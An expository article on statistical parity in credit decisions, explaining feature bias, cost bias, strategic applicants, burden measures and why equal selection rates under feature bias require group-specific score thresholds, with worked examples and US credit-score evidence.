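# Feature bias and group-specific decision thresholds under statistical parity

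## Scores, thresholds, equal selection rates and strategic applicants

A lender that decides by credit score accepts every applicant whose score reaches a cut-off. If one social group's scores run lower than another's, a lender with a single cut-off accepts a smaller share of that group. Statistical parity is a fairness requirement that the lender accept the same share of both groups. A lender that still decides by score can usually meet it only by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Discussion of these cut-offs mostly concerns who gets the loans, but people can also respond to a cut-off by working to raise their scores. One group may have to do more of this work than the other even when the lender accepts the same share of both.

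The score is the number x on which the lender bases its decision, with higher numbers better for the applicant, and the threshold is the lowest score that the lender accepts. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Their example threshold was 620, a common requirement for prime-rate loans at that time. A person in these data defaults by leaving a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months, and a person who does not default is "qualified". In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) used the same scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and found that the chance of repayment rises with the score throughout. A threshold is therefore a sensible rule, because anyone who scores higher than an accepted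 applicant is at least as good a risk.

An invented example with twenty applicants introduces the remaining terms. Group 0 is the disadvantaged group, and group 1 is the advantaged group.

| Group | Scores of its ten applicants | Number accepted at a threshold of 60 | Threshold that accepts four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80 | 3 | 55 |
| Group 1 | 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 95 | 6 | 70 |

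A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the lender accepts. At a threshold of 60, the selection rate is 30% for group 0 and 60% for group 1.

A group's cumulative distribution, written F0 for group 0 and F1 for group 1, gives the share of the group below each score. Seven of the ten people in group 0 score below 60, so F0(60) = 0.7, while F1(60) = 0.4. (Textbooks usually count people at or below the score, which gives the same result when scores vary continuously.) The selection rate at a threshold t is the remaining share, 1 − F(t). A quantile is the score below which a given share of the group lies. To accept the top 40% of a group, the lender sets the threshold at the group's 0.6 quantile, which is 55 in group 0 and 70 in group 1. In this example, F0 is higher than F1 at every score where they differ, which is roughly what the literature calls feature bias.

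### Equal selection rates

Write f(X) = 1 for acceptance and Z for the group. Statistical parity is then the condition

P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 0) = P(f(X) = 1 | Z = 1).

For a lender with thresholds t0 and t1, statistical parity requires 1 − F0(t0) = 1 − F1(t1), or F0(t0) = F1(t1), so each threshold must reject the same share of its own group. In the example, thresholds of 55 and 70 satisfy this, and so do 50 and 65, which accept half of each group. Parity alone therefore does not determine which pair the lender will use.

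*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists demographic parity, equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking among the names for statistical parity. Some authors call the quantity that parity equalises the "statistical rate". In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave an early formal definition with a tolerance, which lets the rates differ by a small amount. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 American guidelines on employee selection, an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The single threshold of 60 would fail that test, since one group's rate of 30% is only half the other's 60%.

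People who want parity often argue that the gap in scores comes from faulty measurement or from unjust disparities in people's lives. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) reconstruct this argument in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* and show by counterexample that it does not hold in every case. Parity also ignores whether applicants are qualified. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could accept creditworthy applicants from one group and uncreditworthy applicants from the other and still comply, while a perfect predictor of repayment would violate parity wherever repayment rates differ.

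A group's true positive rate is the share of its qualified members the lender accepts. Equal opportunity, the criterion Hardt and colleagues proposed instead of parity, requires that rate to be the same in both groups.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

All these definitions treat scores as fixed, but applicants who know the threshold have a reason to reach it. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for such applicants. The name and the standard model come from *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), who credit Brückner and Scheffer (2011) with the closest earlier work. Their opening example is a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school based admission on the number of books, parents could fill an attic with unread books to get their children admitted.

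The model is a game with two moves. First the institution publishes its rule and commits to it. Then each person, knowing the rule, chooses whether to change the score from x to some x' at a cost c(x, x'). With acceptance worth 1 and rejection worth 0, the person's payoff is

f(x') − c(x, x'),

and the x' that makes this largest is the person's best response. Economists call a game of this form, in which one side commits and the other reacts, a Stackelberg game. Hardt and colleagues label the two outcomes −1 and +1, so in their version the gain from acceptance is 2. The choice of unit changes nothing of substance.

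The usual, mild assumptions are that staying put or lowering one's score costs nothing, that a higher target costs more, and that the same target costs more from a lower starting point. The simplest cost that fits is a constant amount per point, c(x, x') = a(x' − x) for upward moves. Under a threshold t, the best response for someone at or above t is to do nothing. Someone below t moves exactly to t if that costs less than 1, since any further points would be wasted, and stays put and is rejected if it costs more. At 0.03 per point, for instance, a gap of 33 points is worth closing but a gap of 34 is not. Papers differ on what a person does when the cost is exactly 1, which matters only in examples with a handful of scores.

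These assumptions also explain why the literature can focus on thresholds. Suppose a lender accepted scores from 60 to 70 but refused 75. An applicant at 75 could freely lower their score to 70, so the refusal would have no effect. Braverman and Garg (2020) use this argument in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* to show that any non-random rule is equivalent to a threshold at its lowest accepted score.

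An institution that foresees applicants' strategic response will want a higher threshold. Braverman and Garg give an example with scores from 1 to 100, in which a person is qualified at 50 or above, admission is worth 1, and each added point costs a third. A threshold of 50 would admit unqualified people who had bought a point or two. A threshold of 52 admits all the qualified people and no one else, because someone at 49 would have to pay the full value of admission and does not bother, while someone at 50 pays two-thirds and gets in. However, qualified people at 50 and 51 now have to pay to be admitted.

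That example assumes that a bought point adds nothing to a person's qualifications, which is the defining feature of manipulation. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish manipulation from improvement in causal terms. Manipulation, or gaming, is a response that changes the decision but not the true outcome, while improvement also changes the true outcome for the better.

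Lending has examples of both manipulation and improvement. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) illustrates manipulation with two people who have the same income, card debt and credit limit, and who each receive a $1,200 government payment. One puts all of it towards the card debt, while the other puts $600 towards the debt and saves $600. The first ends up with the higher credit score, because the score depends partly on how much of the credit limit a person is using, yet the two have the same resources and arguably much the same chance of repaying a loan. A borrower who finds better-paid work and clears debts with the extra earnings would be an example of improvement, because both the score and the ability to repay go up.

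The line between gaming and improvement is not always clear. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Whether extra contributions count as improvement depends on whether contributing makes people better engineers or is merely something good engineers do, and the company may not know which. They also point out that the word "gaming" tends to reflect the disapproval of whoever runs the system. Keswani and Celis instead treat manipulation as a means of recourse for people whom an institution has wrongly turned down.

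The original model leaves out improvement. More recent work, such as *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), allows for both gaming and improvement. The difference matters a great deal to the lender, whose loans go bad if applicants game their scores but not if they become more creditworthy. It matters less for the applicant's costs, because the distance to the threshold is the same either way.

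### Burden and effort spent

How hard a threshold is on applicants can be measured by burden or by effort spent, and the two measures can give opposite answers. A person's burden is the least effort that would get them accepted, whether or not they make it. Effort spent is the effort they actually make after weighing it against the gain.

The applicant in group 0 with a score of 20 faces a threshold of 60, and each additional point takes 0.03 in effort. Closing the 40-point gap would take 1.2, but acceptance is worth only 1, so the applicant stays at 20. This applicant's burden is therefore 1.2, the highest in the group, while their actual effort is zero. For the applicant at 50, burden and effort are both 0.3, because that gap is worth closing. Both are zero for anyone already above the threshold.

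Averaged over all ten members of group 0, the burden is 0.435 and the effort spent is 0.315. If the cost per point doubles to 0.06, the burden also doubles, to 0.87. The effort spent falls to 0.18, because only the three people within 15 points of the threshold still find it worthwhile to raise their scores. Judged by effort spent alone, the group would seem better off, even though three of the six people who raised their scores at the lower cost no longer do so. Braverman and Garg make the general point that higher costs always mean a higher burden but need not mean more effort spent. This applies to cost bias, where the same change in score costs one group more than the other.

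Milli and colleagues, who introduced the measure under the name "social burden", prefer it because it assumes less about behaviour. The other measure, effort spent, is meaningful only if people respond optimally, and they doubt that people do. Braverman and Garg defend a version of effort spent that is restricted to qualified people, which they call the cost of strategy. A qualified person with a very low score has a high burden under almost any threshold, and in their view this may be the fault of a score that represents qualifications badly, not of strategic behaviour. That is a fair point about blame, but the burden seems the better measure for comparing how hard acceptance is to reach, because it still counts the people who have given up.

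Papers define burden differently. Milli and colleagues average it over qualified people only, but they also define a version that covers everyone in the group, which fits parity better because parity also counts everyone. Keswani and Celis use the best response in their formula for burden, which read literally would measure effort spent. Their results, however, count the full distance to the threshold for every rejected person, and so concern the burden. Other papers average over rejected people only, which can hide a disparity, as Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. Suppose a lender rejects 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size, and reversing a rejection takes the same effort on average in both. An average over the rejected shows no disparity, although ten times as many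 people in the second group face that effort.

They correct for this by multiplying the average cost among the rejected by the share rejected, which gives the burden over the whole group. In the example with a price of 0.03, seven of the ten people in group 0 are rejected, at an average cost of about 0.62, and 0.7 × 0.62 gives the earlier figure of 0.435, allowing for rounding. The burden gap is the burden of group 0 minus that of group 1, so a positive gap means that acceptance is harder to reach for the disadvantaged group.

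Parity equalizes one of the two factors, the share rejected, across groups. The other, the average effort the rejected would need to gain acceptance, still depends on each group's threshold and how far below it the rejected people score. In the example, accepting four people from each group lowers group 0's threshold from 60 to 55 and raises group 1's to 70, but the people in group 0 also start from lower scores. We therefore can't tell from the thresholds alone which group has to work harder to be accepted.

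## What feature bias means and what causes it

In the example with twenty applicants, a larger share of group 0 than of group 1 falls below almost any score. Keswani and Celis turn this pattern into a definition. There is feature bias against group 0 if

F0(x) > F1(x)

at every score x where both shares lie strictly between 0 and 1. The restriction sets aside the two ends of the scale, where at least one group has nobody or everybody below the score. In the example it leaves the scores above 35 and up to 80, and the inequality holds at all of them.

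F0 and F1 can be drawn as two curves over the scale of scores, each rising from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Under feature bias, the curve for group 0 lies above the curve for group 1 the whole way, a relation economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Group 0's curve therefore reaches any given height at a lower score, so all the group's quantiles are lower. If both groups in the example line up from lowest score to highest, each member of group 0 stands opposite someone in group 1 who scores exactly 15 points more. Milli and colleagues explain that dominance means one could turn the advantaged group's distribution into the other group's by moving people only down the scale.

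The applicant from group 0 with a score of 80 still scores higher than eight of the ten people in group 1. A lower average alone is also not enough for feature bias. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 in group 0, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 1. The cumulative curves cross at 70. For any cutoff above 70, a larger share of group 0 than of group 1 scores above the cutoff, so there is no feature bias in the strict sense.

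Milli and colleagues had earlier used a similar inequality to define a group as "disadvantaged in features", but they compare only qualified people, and they compare each person's likelihood of being qualified, given their features, instead of the score. Using likelihoods changes little where the likelihood rises steadily with the score, as it does in credit data. The restriction to qualified people matters more, because a group can have lower scores overall without its qualified members having lower scores. Keswani and Celis let the inequality apply to the whole group or within any chosen sub-population, such as the truly qualified. The whole-group version is the relevant one for statistical parity.

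### Why one group's scores run lower

Both definitions describe how scores are distributed without specifying the cause, and feature bias need not involve an injustice. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that, in American credit records from 2003, the cumulative curve for people under 30 lay above the curve for people aged 62 or older. Their average scores were 34.3 and 68.1 respectively on a scale of 0 to 100, a wider gap than the one between Black and white people. Young people presumably score lower partly because they have had less time to build up a record.

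One possible cause is that the score understates a group. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do non-native speakers of English, however careful they are. Take 100 native and 100 non-native speakers, with half of each group qualified, and suppose the following numbers make errors:

| | Qualified applicants with errors | Unqualified applicants with errors |
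|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Non-native speakers | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Of the 100 applications with errors, 30 come from qualified people, compared with 70 of the 100 without errors. An employer who judges applications by their errors will therefore prefer those without any. Nine in ten qualified native speakers sent an error-free application, but only half of the qualified non-native speakers did. Errors are also weaker evidence against a non-native speaker, since 38% of the non-native applicants with errors are qualified, compared with 14% of the native ones.

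Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, cite research that scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, are skewed by race even apart from differences in who can afford test preparation. In their model, the score that marks an adequately prepared student is therefore lower for the disadvantaged group. They stress that this difference reflects social and historical influences on scores and does not imply that the groups differ in ability.

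Feature bias can also arise when the score treats qualified people in both groups alike, if fewer members of one group are qualified. Let q0 and q1 be the qualified shares of the two groups. Let Q(x) be the share of qualified people who score below x, and U(x) the same share for unqualified people, and suppose that neither depends on the group. Then F0(x) = q0·Q(x) + (1 − q0)·U(x), and likewise for group 1, so

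F0(x) − F1(x) = (q1 − q0)(U(x) − Q(x)).

If unqualified people tend to score lower, U(x) is larger than Q(x), and there is feature bias against the group with fewer qualified members. That group's qualified members score just as well as the other group's, so it is not "disadvantaged in features" in Milli and colleagues' sense.

Third, the features may act as proxies for group membership. Milli and colleagues mention postcodes and names, which can reveal a person's race. If a smaller share of group 0 is qualified, a model that uses such features will give lower scores to everyone who appears to belong to group 0, including the qualified. In the extreme case, the features reveal only the group. If 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay their loans, a score equal to the percentage chance of repayment will then be 40 for everyone in group 0 and 60 for everyone in group 1. These scores are correct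 on average for each group, but a member of group 0 who is certain to repay still gets 40.

With data on who turned out to be qualified, one can tell these causes apart, at least in their pure forms:

| Cause | Scores of qualified people in group 0, compared with group 1 | At the same score, members of group 0 are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| The score understates group 0 | Lower | More often |
| Fewer members of group 0 are qualified | The same | Less often |
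| The features stand in for the group | Usually lower | Equally often |

More than one of these causes can affect a real score, and they can cancel out. If group 0 were better qualified but the score understated its qualifications, the two curves might coincide. There would then be no feature bias, even though the score was unfair to group 0.

### A score that is ten points too low

The case for separate thresholds is strongest when the whole gap between the groups' scores comes from faulty measurement. Suppose each person has a true creditworthiness s, on the same scale as the score x, and the chance of repayment depends only on s. Both groups have the same distribution of s, and G(s) is the share of people below s. The score is correct for group 1, so x = s, but exactly 10 points too low for group 0, so x = s − 10. Then F0(x) = G(x + 10) is larger than F1(x) = G(x), so there is feature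 bias against group 0.

Suppose also that the lender would make the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone whose true creditworthiness is at least 60. In group 1, this means a score threshold of 60. In group 0, people with a true value of 60 have a score of 50, so the threshold should be 50. The share rejected is F1(60) = G(60) in group 1 and F0(50) = G(60) in group 0. The most accurate thresholds therefore satisfy statistical parity, so requiring parity does not reduce the lender's accuracy.

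No single threshold does as well. At 60, the lender turns away members of group 0 with true values between 60 and 70. At 50, it accepts members of group 1 with true values between 50 and 60. At 55, it makes some mistakes of both kinds.

The same two thresholds still work if the error is 10 points at the cut-off and smaller elsewhere, provided the score ranks the members of group 0 in the right order. Feature bias that varies from person to person is harder to correct. In the job application example, half of the qualified non-native speakers make errors and half do not, so no cut-off on errors can pick out the qualified ones. The result also depends on the groups being alike in every other way. If they differ in the share of people who are creditworthy, the most accurate thresholds no longer give equal selection rates.

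In the example with twenty applicants, the 15-point gap would justify thresholds of 55 and 70 if it came entirely from measurement error and the lender wanted people with a true value of 70 or more. But the same scores could come from a real difference in creditworthiness. To tell which, the lender would have to compare repayment at equal scores. If the score understates the creditworthiness of group 0, members of that group should repay more often than members of group 1 with the same score.

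### Cost bias and biased labels

Feature bias concerns people's initial features, while cost bias concerns how costly those features are to change. Milli and colleagues call a group "disadvantaged in cost" if every change in score costs its members κ times as much as it costs the other group, for some fixed κ above 1. If κ is 1.5 and cost is proportional to distance, a 10-point rise costs a member of the disadvantaged group as much as a 15-point rise costs a member of the other group. Hu and colleagues assume only that the same change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the other group, without a fixed ratio. The costs can include time and information as well as money. Milli and colleagues note, for instance, that many high-achieving students from poor families do not apply to selective colleges, apparently because they know less about them.

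Either bias can exist without the other, since two groups can differ in their scores but not in the cost of improving them, or the reverse. Milli and colleagues think it plausible that Black Americans face both biases in lending, since lower wages make it harder to pay down debt. Cost bias can lead to feature bias over time. If one group has long found it cheaper to take preparation courses or resit a test, its recorded scores will already be higher when the next institution sets a threshold.

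Biased labels are a different problem, because the error is in the record of who is qualified. Suppose an employer judges qualification by supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate group 0. A score that predicted the ratings perfectly would pass the test of comparing outcomes at equal scores, because the outcomes would contain the same error. Milli and colleagues' definition is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the labels to decide whom to compare. The definition for the whole group does not use labels, so wrong labels can affect it only if they influenced the score.

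### The credit-score evidence

The main real-world example of feature bias is the 2003 credit scores mentioned earlier. Researchers usually call them the FICO data, after the best-known American credit score, but they are TransRisk scores from TransUnion, one of the three national credit agencies. For its 2007 report, the Federal Reserve Board obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003, and updated records from the end of 2004. About 20% of these people had no TransRisk score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Information on race came mainly from Social Security card applications.

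The Federal Reserve Board converted the scores to a rank scale with a median of 50. The average rank was 25.6 for Black people, 38.2 for Hispanic people, 54.0 for white people and 54.8 for Asian people. The cumulative shares below are sums of the Board's figures for each tenth of the scale.

| Score up to | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| 20 | 53% | 16% | 12% |
| 30 | 68% | 25% | 20% |
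| 40 | 78% | 35% | 30% |
| 50 | 85% | 45% | 42% |
| 60 | 90% | 55% | 56% |
| 70 | 93% | 65% | 69% |
| 80 | 96% | 75% | 80% |
| 90 | 98% | 88% | 90% |

The share of Black people is larger than the share of white people in every row, as feature bias requires. But the white and Asian curves cross between 50 and 60, so there is no feature bias between those two groups, even though the Asian average is slightly higher.

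The Federal Reserve Board found that the gap in average credit scores between Black and white people fell from 28.3 points to 13.4 after adjusting for age, marital status, estimated income and neighbourhood. Among borrowers who repaid, Milli and colleagues found that the share with scores below any given level was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white borrowers. By their definition, Black borrowers are therefore disadvantaged in features, except possibly at levels where the two shares are equal.

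These records are now more than 23 years old, but researchers still use them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) both draw simulated applicants from the same distributions. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) provide much newer figures in *Credit Access in the United States*, which links credit records to census and tax data. They used VantageScore 4.0, a credit score that runs from 300 to 850. In 2020 the average was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people, and the medians were 743 and 604. Averages and medians cannot show that one curve lies above the other everywhere, but the gap has lasted. At age 40 it was 91 points in 2004 and 94 points in 2020.

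The newer data also give no sign that the score understates Black borrowers' creditworthiness. If it did, Black borrowers would fall behind on payments less often than white borrowers with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650 in 2016, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment over the next four years. The Federal Reserve Board had found the same pattern in the 2003 data. Similarly, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports that Black borrowers at one lender defaulted more often than white borrowers at the same interest rate, although this comparison covers only people who received loans.

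Not all studies find this difference. VantageScore's developer reported none in 2022, but it had inferred race from postcodes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and traced it mainly to that method. They also cite a 2024 study by Blattner and Nelson that found no such difference among mortgage applicants. Still, for the population as a whole, the evidence seems strong that credit scores do not understate Black borrowers' creditworthiness on average.

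Black people who repay their debts have lower credit scores, on average, than white people who do. In an earlier version of their study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found that among people who did not fall seriously behind on payments in the four years after they were scored, Black people's scores averaged 71 points lower than white people's. Among people with no late payments from 1997 to 2020, the gap in 2012 scores was about 13 points.

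These findings are compatible. The score reflects part of the difference in repayment rates between the groups, which lowers the scores of many Black people who go on to repay. Because it does not reflect the whole difference, Black borrowers still fall behind more often at any given score. Bakker and colleagues estimate that a score that also used the information in race would widen the gap from about 100 points to about 130. The 10-point example is therefore a poor model of American credit scores, because there is no general understatement for a lower threshold to correct.

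The labels are an imperfect measure of whether an applicant will repay a new loan, because they record whether the person fell behind on any existing account. People may keep up with a mortgage while missing credit card payments. A low score could also contribute to later defaults, for instance by making loans more expensive. Bakker and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the gap, because the gap appears early in adulthood and the most common early arrears are on bills such as phone and electricity, whose terms are much the same for everyone.

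A real difference in repayment does not mean that the borrowers are to blame for it. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps between groups. They also compare children who moved at different ages, and attribute more than half of the repayment differences between home counties to where people grew up.

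## Why equal selection rates require different thresholds

Feature bias can have several causes, but its effect on a lender with a single threshold is always the same. At a threshold t, group 1's selection rate is higher than group 0's by

(1 − F1(t)) − (1 − F0(t)) = F0(t) − F1(t).

Under feature bias, this difference is positive at every threshold that accepts some but not all of each group.

For a numerical example, suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 10. The mean is 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 0, and the groups are equally large. A lender that wants to accept about 30% of all applicants with a single threshold has to set it at 60.9. That is 0.09 standard deviations above group 1's mean but 1.09 above group 0's, so the lender accepts 46% of group 1 and only 14% of group 0. Other thresholds give other gaps:

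| Single threshold | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| 50 | 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 55 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 60 | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| 70 | 2% | 16% | 14 |

The gap is largest at 55, where the two bell curves are equally high. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das et al., 2021) gives a general condition for this pattern. Suppose that group 1 is under-represented among people with scores below some point and over-represented among people with scores above it. Then no threshold shared by both groups favours group 0, and the gap rises to a single peak at that point and then falls. A lender that uses one threshold for both groups can therefore narrow the gap only by moving the threshold away from the peak, towards accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one.

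### Each group's own quantile

To accept a share s of both groups, the lender must set each group's threshold at that group's (1 − s) quantile, so that F0(t0) = F1(t1) = 1 − s. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, apply the same fact to thresholds on a person's probability of being qualified.

Under feature bias, group 0's quantile is lower than group 1's. If the lender applied group 1's threshold t1 to group 0, it would reject a share F0(t1) of group 0, which is more than 1 − s. To reject only 1 − s of group 0, the lender must use a lower threshold for that group, so t0 is below t1 for every selection rate s strictly between 0 and 1.

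In the example, parity at a 30% selection rate requires setting each group's threshold at its 0.7 quantile. In any normal distribution this lies 0.524 standard deviations above the mean, which gives thresholds of 65.2 for group 1 and 55.2 for group 0. If each group has 1,000 members, switching from a single threshold of 60.9 to these thresholds raises the number accepted in group 0 from 138 to 300 and reduces the number in group 1 from 464 to 300, so the total only falls from 602 to 600.

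*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) uses the term "quantile bias" for the distance between the two groups' quantiles, which is also the distance needed between their thresholds. In the normal example this distance is 10 points at every selection rate, because the two curves have the same shape. In real data it can vary with the selection rate. In the Federal Reserve Board's figures for 2003, a threshold of 50 on the rank scale accepts about 55% of white people, and accepting the same share of Black people would take a threshold of roughly 17, a distance of about 33 points. A threshold of 80 accepts 25% of white people, and the matching threshold for Black people is about 37, a distance of about 43 points.

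Keswani and Celis tested single thresholds on about 116,000 scores for white people and 16,000 for Black people, drawn from the same data. They found that whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100 selected white people at a higher rate.

### Rules without a sharp cut-off

A lender generally cannot avoid separate thresholds by randomizing its decisions, for instance by accepting everyone above 60, tossing a coin for everyone between 50 and 60, and rejecting the rest. Let a(x) be the probability that the lender accepts someone with score x. If a(x) does not depend on the group and never falls as the score rises, then under feature bias the rule achieves parity only if a(x) is the same for every score.

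The proof treats the rule as a random choice of threshold. The lender draws a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone for whom a(x) is at least U, so each person is accepted with probability a(x). Because a(x) never decreases as the score x rises, each draw gives a single threshold T for both groups, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above T and no one who scores below it.

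The overall gap in selection rates is the average of F0(T) − F1(T) over the possible draws of T. Under stochastic dominance, this difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever T separates some applicants from others. The average can therefore be zero only if almost every draw accepts everyone or no one, which gives all applicants the same chance of selection whatever their score.

The coin-toss rule applies a threshold of 50 or 60 with equal probability. In the normal example, a threshold of 50 accepts 50% of group 0 and 84% of group 1, while a threshold of 60 accepts 16% and 50%. The rule therefore accepts 33% of group 0 and 67% of group 1, a gap of 34 points, which is the same as the gap under either threshold alone.

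*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) uses a similar argument about mixtures to show that a group-blind threshold, even a randomised one, can fail to equalise precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a related result for predictions of a quantity such as a salary. They require predictions to have the same distribution in each group and assume that the features never reveal a person's group with certainty. If the best group-blind prediction violates parity, no group-blind prediction that satisfies parity can keep people within each group in the same order. Their theorem also covers predictions from several features, where a group-blind rule has more room to achieve parity. It does not require feature bias, but it concerns predictions that must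 preserve a strict order, which a yes-or-no decision cannot do.

### Exceptions to the requirement

Parity does not require different thresholds if the lender accepts everyone or no one. Hardt et al. and Lipton et al. both treat such rules as trivial solutions. A lender could also achieve parity at any selection rate by ignoring the scores and accepting each applicant with the same probability, such as 30%.

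A more practical exception is to tolerate a gap in selection rates. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) says the acceptable size of this gap depends on the application and on policy, and advises against aiming for exact parity because doing so reduces accuracy. A small tolerance does little to help a lender that uses a single threshold, though. To keep the gap within 5 percentage points in the normal example, the lender would have to set the threshold at 76 or higher, accepting at most 3% of all applicants, or at 34 or lower, accepting at least 97%.

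The result also depends on whether the tolerance applies to the difference between the rates or to their ratio. At a threshold of 76, the difference is only 5 percentage points, but members of group 1 are nearly 12 times as likely to be accepted. This would violate the four-fifths rule, which uses the ratio. A single threshold satisfies that rule only at about 42.7 or below, where the lender accepts at least 86% of all applicants.

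A lender that accepts 30% overall would still need two thresholds under the four-fifths rule. It could accept 33.3% of group 1 and 26.7% of group 0 with thresholds of 64.3 and 56.2, about 8 points apart instead of the 10 that exact parity requires. Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule that keeps selection rates within a tolerated gap or ratio still uses one threshold per group. The two thresholds can be equal if the lender's preferred single threshold already complies.

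Ties complicate matters in a different way. Suppose a score has only three levels:

| Score | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 60% | 50% |

Without a lottery, the lender can accept 10%, 40% or 100% of group 0, and 20%, 50% or 100% of group 1, so no pair of thresholds gives equal rates unless the lender accepts everyone or no one. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) solve this with a randomised threshold, which accepts everyone above a score c, no one below it, and a fixed fraction of those exactly at c. They show that each group then has essentially one such rule for each selection rate.

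To accept 30% of each group, the lender accepts everyone with a high score, along with two-thirds of the middle-scoring applicants in group 0 and one-third of those in group 1. The threshold is nominally the same for both groups, but a middle-scoring applicant is twice as likely to be accepted in group 0. When applicants tie at the threshold, parity can require different acceptance probabilities for the two groups, so the rule still has to take group membership into account.

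The last exception is a rule that rejects people with high scores. In the normal example, a lender could accept everyone who scores between 50.6 and 59.4 and reject everyone else. This band is centred on 55, halfway between the two means, so it contains the same share of each group, 30%. The rule is group-blind, involves no lottery and satisfies parity exactly, but it rejects the highest-scoring 52% of group 1 and 17% of group 0.

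Statistical parity does not require selecting the strongest candidates in each group. *The Price of Diversity* (2021) makes this point about college admissions. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) gives an example in which men's and women's heights are distributed the same way, and a sports team satisfies parity by accepting the taller half of the men and the shorter half of the women.

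Few lenders would want such a rule, and it would not work for long if applicants could freely lower their scores. Everyone above 59.4 would drop into the band, as in Braverman and Garg's argument. The rule would then act as a single threshold of 50.6, which accepts 47% of group 0 and 83% of group 1.

### A lower average is not enough

All the results so far assume feature bias. A lower average does not guarantee feature bias, because the cumulative curves can still cross. Suppose both groups have normal distributions, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 for group 0, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for group 1.

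| Single threshold | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 31% | 50% |
| 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 70 | 7% | 2% |

A score of 60 is one standard deviation above the mean in both groups, so the two cumulative curves cross there and a single threshold of 60 accepts 16% of each group. A lower threshold accepts a larger share of group 1, while a higher one accepts a larger share of group 0, whose scores are more widely spread. The condition from Estornell and colleagues fails here because this wider spread makes group 0 over-represented at both ends of the scale.

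Under parity, which group needs the higher threshold also depends on the selection rate. At a rate of 30%, the thresholds are 50.5 for group 0 and 55.2 for group 1. At 5%, they are 72.9 and 66.4, so the group with the lower average needs the higher threshold.

Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross exactly once. Write μ0 and μ1 for the means and σ0 and σ1 for the standard deviations. A score that lies z standard deviations above the mean in both groups must equal both μ0 + zσ0 and μ1 + zσ1, which gives

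z = (μ1 − μ0) / (σ0 − σ1).

In the example, z is 10/10 = 1. If the standard deviations are equal and the means differ, the curves never cross, so the main example has no such exception.

If the means are equal, z is 0 and the curves cross at the mean, where a single threshold accepts half of each group. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) study this case in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. In their model, candidates from both groups are equally good on average, but an employer's estimates of their quality are noisier for one group. If the employer picks the candidates with the highest estimates, the selection rates are equal only when it selects exactly half of all candidates. When it selects fewer than half, as is usual, the group with the less noisy estimates is under-represented.

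Equal average scores are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for parity. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which the same scores satisfy parity at a threshold of 0.49 but not at 0.55. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) addresses this problem by requiring parity at every threshold, which means the two groups must have the same distribution of scores. In the credit data, the white and Asian curves cross somewhere between 50 and 60, and a single threshold at that point would accept equal shares of both groups.

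The exception matters for a claim Keswani and Celis make about simulated data. They draw 500 scores for each group from normal distributions, with a lower mean for group 0 and with σ1 half of σ0. They write that feature bias is then likely, and that any classifier trained on these data "will have to use group-specific thresholds" to achieve statistical parity.

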